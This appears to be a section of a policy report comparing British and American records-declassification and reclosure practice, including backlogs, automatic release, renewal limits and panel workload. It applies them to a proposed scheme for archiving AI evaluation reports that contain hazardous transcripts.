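The Foreign Office, now the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), shows how long a backlog can last. The May minutes of the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives (2025) record that members discussed the department's "inability to meet its statutory duties". The FCDO had told the Council that it risked missing its record-keeping obligations. The Council's chair then wrote to the department's most senior official. The FCDO replied in September, but according to The National Archives, the Council remained concerned.

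The FCDO (2025) had expected to finish preparing its high-priority files from 1983 to 2002 around 2027, but in August it moved the target for the remaining ones to the end of 2029. Even the newest of these files should have reached the archive by the end of 2022. It will start on the lower-priority files from the same years only after finishing these, so some could be more than 45 years old before anyone reviews them.

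On average, the FCDO withholds only around 1 per cent of the information it reviews for release, so the delay mostly affects harmless papers that nobody has had time to check. Kestrel's score tables could be delayed in the same way if they had to wait for a reviewer who was still working through the transcripts.

The Council was also worried that departments were choosing inconsistently between retaining records on security grounds and sending them to the archive closed. It noticed this most in records whose release might damage international relations, and raised it with the FCDO and the Cabinet Office, the departments most concerned. The choice matters because a department that retains a record also answers requests for it, whereas the archive decides whether an exemption applies to a closed record. The Cabinet Office now runs AISI, so office habit could determine whether reports like Kestrel's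 are retained or sent to the archive. A scheme for AI reports should fix in advance which parts go to the custodian.

### Automatic declassification in the United States

American presidents have tried to prevent backlogs by making release automatic. In April 1995 Bill Clinton ordered that classified records of permanent value would lose their classification after 25 years, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". Agencies had until April 2000 to deal with all such records from before 1975, which officials initially estimated at more than 1.5 billion pages.

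Agencies could exempt information on nine grounds (David, *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, 2007). One covered information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction, which would presumably include Kestrel's biology transcripts. Agencies could also ask the White House to exempt whole series of files. In 1998 it exempted 94.5 million pages held by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), or 60 per cent of the agency's records under the order. The programme did not cover nuclear weapons designs, because a separate statute governs them.

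Many records also needed approval from more than one agency. If a navy file contained information about the air force's electronic countermeasures, the navy had to refer it to the air force, because only the air force could declassify that information. The Kestrel report could need similar referrals if GCHQ had written some of the questions and Northmoor had supplied the annex.

Agencies missed the first deadline, and successive presidents replaced it.

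| Order | New deadline for the oldest records |
|---|---|
| 1995 | April 2000 |
| 1999 | October 2001, or April 2003 if several agencies had an interest |
| 2003 | End of 2006, with three more years if several agencies had an interest |
| 2009 | For records referred to another agency, three years after the referral |

The extra periods could be added together. David (2013), in *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, gives the example of a 1962 roll of army microfilm that also concerned the State Department. The roll received five extra years for its format and three for the second agency, which moved its date from the end of 2006 to the end of 2014.

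Clinton had expected agencies to manage the risk by sampling many of their files, but nearly all agencies read every line. Reviewers released some nuclear information by mistake, and in 1998 Congress responded by requiring a page-by-page review of any series of files unless it was highly unlikely to contain such information. Few series passed that test. Fifteen years later, this requirement was the main reason the new National Declassification Center expected to miss its deadline for a backlog of 361 million pages. By the end of 2012, the center had fully processed almost 94 million pages and released 57 million. Most reviewers withheld a whole document if a single word still needed protection.

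The programme's automatic declassification rarely took effect. The only records David knew to have been declassified this way at the end of 2006 were 270 million pages from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The FBI had obtained a permanent exemption for all its records in 1995, then stopped relying on it in 2006 after a preliminary review showed it was unnecessary. A blanket exemption for AI evaluations could last just as long without anyone checking whether it was needed.

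Even so, the threat of automatic release seems to have made agencies work faster. They declassified fewer than 100 million pages in the fourteen years before Clinton's order took effect, but about 1.3 billion from 1995 to 2011. David doubts the second figure, since several agencies may have counted the same document, but double counting is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The 2009 order also set a 50-year limit for most exempted information. Agencies could withhold three kinds for another 25 years: the identities of confidential human sources, the identities of human intelligence sources, and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction.

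Blanton and Harper (2023) gave the Senate a much bleaker account. They spoke for the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group that requests secret records and sues agencies to get them, so theirs is an advocate's view. They said that exemptions had left the 25-year rule with "no sunset action at all", a stronger claim than David's figures support. They also reported that an appeals panel of officials from several agencies had ruled for declassification more than 75 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that agencies keep some records secret for too long, but it does not show that three-quarters of all secrets are unnecessary, because people choose which refusals to appeal. The panel's success attracted more appeals than its staff could handle, and it had a backlog of 1,317 cases.

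Blanton and Harper wanted the government to release records in the lowest class of secrecy after 15 years, without review. They cited a former head of the office that oversees classification, who had said in 1996 that reviewers declassified more than 99 per cent of material at least 40 years old. That figure supports automatic release for information whose danger fades, but not for the instructions in Kestrel's biology transcripts.

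More recent figures cover freedom of information requests, which are separate from automatic declassification. The Office of Government Information Services reports that backlogs at 25 federal departments and agencies grew by 27 per cent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years (OGIS, 2026). The US National Archives' *Quarterly FOIA Report* lists 6,504 overdue requests in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, when the agency received slightly more requests than it processed. These figures suggest that American agencies still lack the staff to keep up.

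### Closing records again

In Britain, The National Archives can withdraw an open record that should have been withheld, a process it calls reclosure. A member of the public, a government department or the archive's own staff can request it. The archive may suspend access immediately and mark the record "Access Under Review" in its catalogue while a panel of its staff considers the case.

The archive reclosed 45 records in 2019 and 470 in 2023, according to *A move to make Parliament's archives more accessible could do the opposite* by Alison McClean, an academic at the University of Bristol. She found that only six of the 2023 closures began with a member of the public and one with a department. In *Access under review*, she cites a reply from the archive that put the number of records awaiting a decision at more than 23,000 in November 2023.

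Part of the rise in 2023 came from clearing old cases. The National Archives' *Macro-review for reclosure* (2026) describes a backlog of 742 cases in April 2023, much lower than McClean's figure, perhaps because one case can cover many documents. To reduce the backlog, staff sampled criminal files in bulk instead of reading each one closely. They put 267 files before the panel that year, and the panel closed 263 of them in full. Those files probably account for more than half of the year's 470 closures.

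McClean's main legal objection is that the archive applies exemptions to records that people have been able to read for years. She argues that it is unclear whether Parliament meant the Freedom of Information Act to work backwards in this way. She also objects that the archive's staff made the decisions without outside scrutiny.

In The National Archives' *Operation of the Reclosure Policy* (2024), the archive replied that its duty to provide access covers only records that the public is entitled to see under that Act. On this reading, an exemption that applies today justifies closing a record whatever its earlier status. The argument is plausible for a record the panel has assessed, but weaker for one the archive withdraws before anyone has decided whether an exemption applies. The archive pointed out that people can still request such a record under the Act. It also denied having a policy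 of searching for records to close, and said that staff come across sensitive material during other work.

The archive also has practical reasons for closing records again. It released many older records under laws that gave less protection to living people's home addresses, medical details and other personal information, and departments missed sensitive information when they reviewed their files.

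The Council endorsed a redrafted policy in May 2025 that addresses some of the criticism. The National Archives must now consider redaction before closing a whole record, and the Council sees a summary of decisions that rely on qualified exemptions. If a decision relies only on absolute exemptions, the deputy chief executive, who also chairs the panel that made it, does the final check. Someone who asks for a reclosure can appeal to the chief executive if the panel refuses, but a reader who loses access has no equivalent appeal under the policy and has to make a freedom of information request.

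Such requests have exposed mistakes. McClean asked for records of a 1935 criminal trial that the archive had closed to protect the defendant's only child. The child had died sixteen years before the closure, and the archive reopened the records. Other requesters have found errors in the bulk review. According to The National Archives, staff had not always checked whether an earlier request had established that a file could be open.

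The closest parallel to a hazardous AI report is a review of technical files on nuclear subjects. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records* (2025) reports that the archive has returned more than 70,000 withdrawn files since the review began. About 3,800 of the last 9,000 were still withdrawn in October 2025. If those are the only ones left, roughly 95 per cent of the files have proved fit for release, but readers could not see them while officials checked for files that should stay closed.

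Requests did little to help them, because the ministry considers each one against the Act's rule on excessively burdensome requests. Officials were also slow to release the files. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records update* (2024), they had released just over 1,300 of the last 9,000 by January 2024. At the rate they worked between then and October 2025, they would finish around the middle of 2027.

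### Which mistake can be undone

Reclosure works best for a paper file that few people have read. It prevents new readers from seeing the original but doesn't remove notes, photographs or books already based on it. In 2023, the archive withdrew a record about a secret British propaganda unit that a historian had already described in a book.

A Kestrel transcript would spread much faster, because readers could copy it from the custodian's website within minutes. Removing it the next day would mainly inconvenience people who wanted to check AISI's work. The National Archives' policy is to remind people who hold copies of reclosed records that data protection law still applies to them. That may protect a witness's address, but it wouldn't restrict the sharing of instructions for an attack.

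The custodian can correct a mistaken extension later, but each renewal adds to the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a cyber transcript is still dangerous. Releasing a dangerous transcript would do 100 units of harm, and each extra year of secrecy does 2 units. The expected harm from releasing it now is 5 units. If testers can find out within a year whether it is dangerous, waiting is better, because it does 2 units of harm and will usually end in a safe release.

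If nobody does the tests, the panel will face the same 5 per cent chance a year later and will have lost 2 units. Three such renewals would lose 6 units, more than the expected harm from releasing the transcript at the start. An extension for cyber material is therefore worth granting only if the danger will fade or someone will learn more about it.

A limit that makes sense for most of the report would be reckless for the biology transcripts. If releasing them by mistake would do 100,000 units of harm, a 5 per cent chance of danger gives an expected harm of 5,000, and renewals would take 2,500 years to do as much harm.

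The custodian could make some releases easier to reverse by opening the records in stages. Approved readers might be allowed to read a passage under supervision, but not copy it, for a month before it went online. Members of the public already alert The National Archives to sensitive material they find in its reading rooms, and expert readers might notice a danger that the panel had missed.

### Limits on renewal

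The simplest way to prevent endless renewal is to limit the number of extensions. For Kestrel's scores and company information, the scheme could allow one extension of up to three months for a backlog, and two of up to a year each for continuing danger. After that, the custodian would publish. The limits should be in an Act of Parliament, because American presidents repeatedly postponed deadlines that existed only in their own orders. But a statutory limit is not enough by itself, because British departments can miss a statutory deadline with ministerial approval.

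The biology transcripts need an exception, like the US one for key weapons designs. American agencies stretched exceptions to cover whole series of files, so the panel should apply this one page by page when the custodian receives the report. It should also set a new review date every time it renews the closure.

Each extension could also be harder to get than the last. For a first extension, AISI or Northmoor might have to show that release would be likely to cause harm, and for a second, that harm was more likely than not. The number of votes needed could rise from three to four. This would suit the company annex, where Northmoor should eventually be able to name a rival that could still benefit, but not a transcript that one reader in a million might use to kill thousands of people, because that harm would be enormous but unlikely. For such a transcript, the panel should instead require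 new evidence each time, such as a recent test of whether a freely available model can already produce the same instructions.

Automatic release would do most to prevent backlogs, but it works only if the evaluator separates the report's parts properly at the start. If AISI put a working attack in a footnote to the score tables, the custodian might publish it by mistake, and ministers might respond, as Congress did, by requiring someone to reread everything. AISI should write the scores and the finding as separate documents, and a second reader should check them when AISI deposits the report.

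Published reasons help outsiders find errors. McClean could challenge the closure of the trial records because she learned whom the archive was trying to protect. The FCDO's public timetable lets anyone see that its target has slipped. For the cyber transcripts, the custodian could publish the ground for each renewal, the date of the last test, the number of previous extensions and the next review date. None of this would tell an attacker how to carry out the attack. Publishing these details would not give the custodian more staff, however, and the FCDO is still behind schedule despite its public timetable.

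The reviewer's funding also needs to grow with its workload. The National Archives now charges £42.25 for a standard request for a military service record, a fee meant to cover the cost of the service. An AI custodian could charge developers a fee when they deposit a report and another for each extension they request. The extension fee would also discourage routine requests, although it would have to be high to deter a large developer.

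### How the work would grow

The earlier estimate of about £145,000 a year in panel fees assumed 15 reports a year and five days' work on each, with no allowance for renewals. To see what renewals would add, assume that:

- the five-member panel spends one day approving the terms for each report, and one day on the first review of each of four parts: the company information, the test questions and method, the cyber transcripts and the biology transcripts
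- scores and weaknesses open automatically, but AISI or the developer asks for more time in one case out of five
- a third of the first reviews, leaving aside biology, lead to a second review
- every report has biology transcripts that stay closed and come back to the panel every two years
- each request for more time or repeat review takes half a day

| Work | Panel days in year 10 | Panel days in year 20 |
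|---|---|---|
| Approving terms | 15 | 15 |
| First reviews | 60 | 60 |
| Requests for more time | 3 | 3 |
| Second reviews, except biology | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Repeat reviews of biology transcripts | 22.5 | 60 |
| Total | 108 | 145.5 |

Fees at the Advisory Council's daily rate would be about £208,000 in the tenth year and £281,000 in the twentieth. These totals leave out staff, secure rooms and any new technical tests. They may overstate the work on biology, because some models will produce nothing dangerous. But if evaluators deposited 30 reports a year, every figure would double.

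The panel could run short of time before it ran short of money. Council members can claim for at most 24 days a year. Under the same limit, a pool of 20 people could staff 96 panel days a year, which would be too few by the tenth year. Delays in reviewing the biology transcripts would do little harm, because the transcripts would stay closed in the meantime. But if the panel reviewed the oldest cases first, old biology transcripts would hold up newer cyber transcripts that might be ready for release.

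The panel could save time by reviewing biology transcripts in batches by subject, since a single advance in public knowledge might affect dozens of reports. The National Archives' bulk review was quick for the same reason, but it closed files that reviewers would have opened if they had read them more closely. Staff would need to take out any transcript that did not fit its batch and give it a full review.
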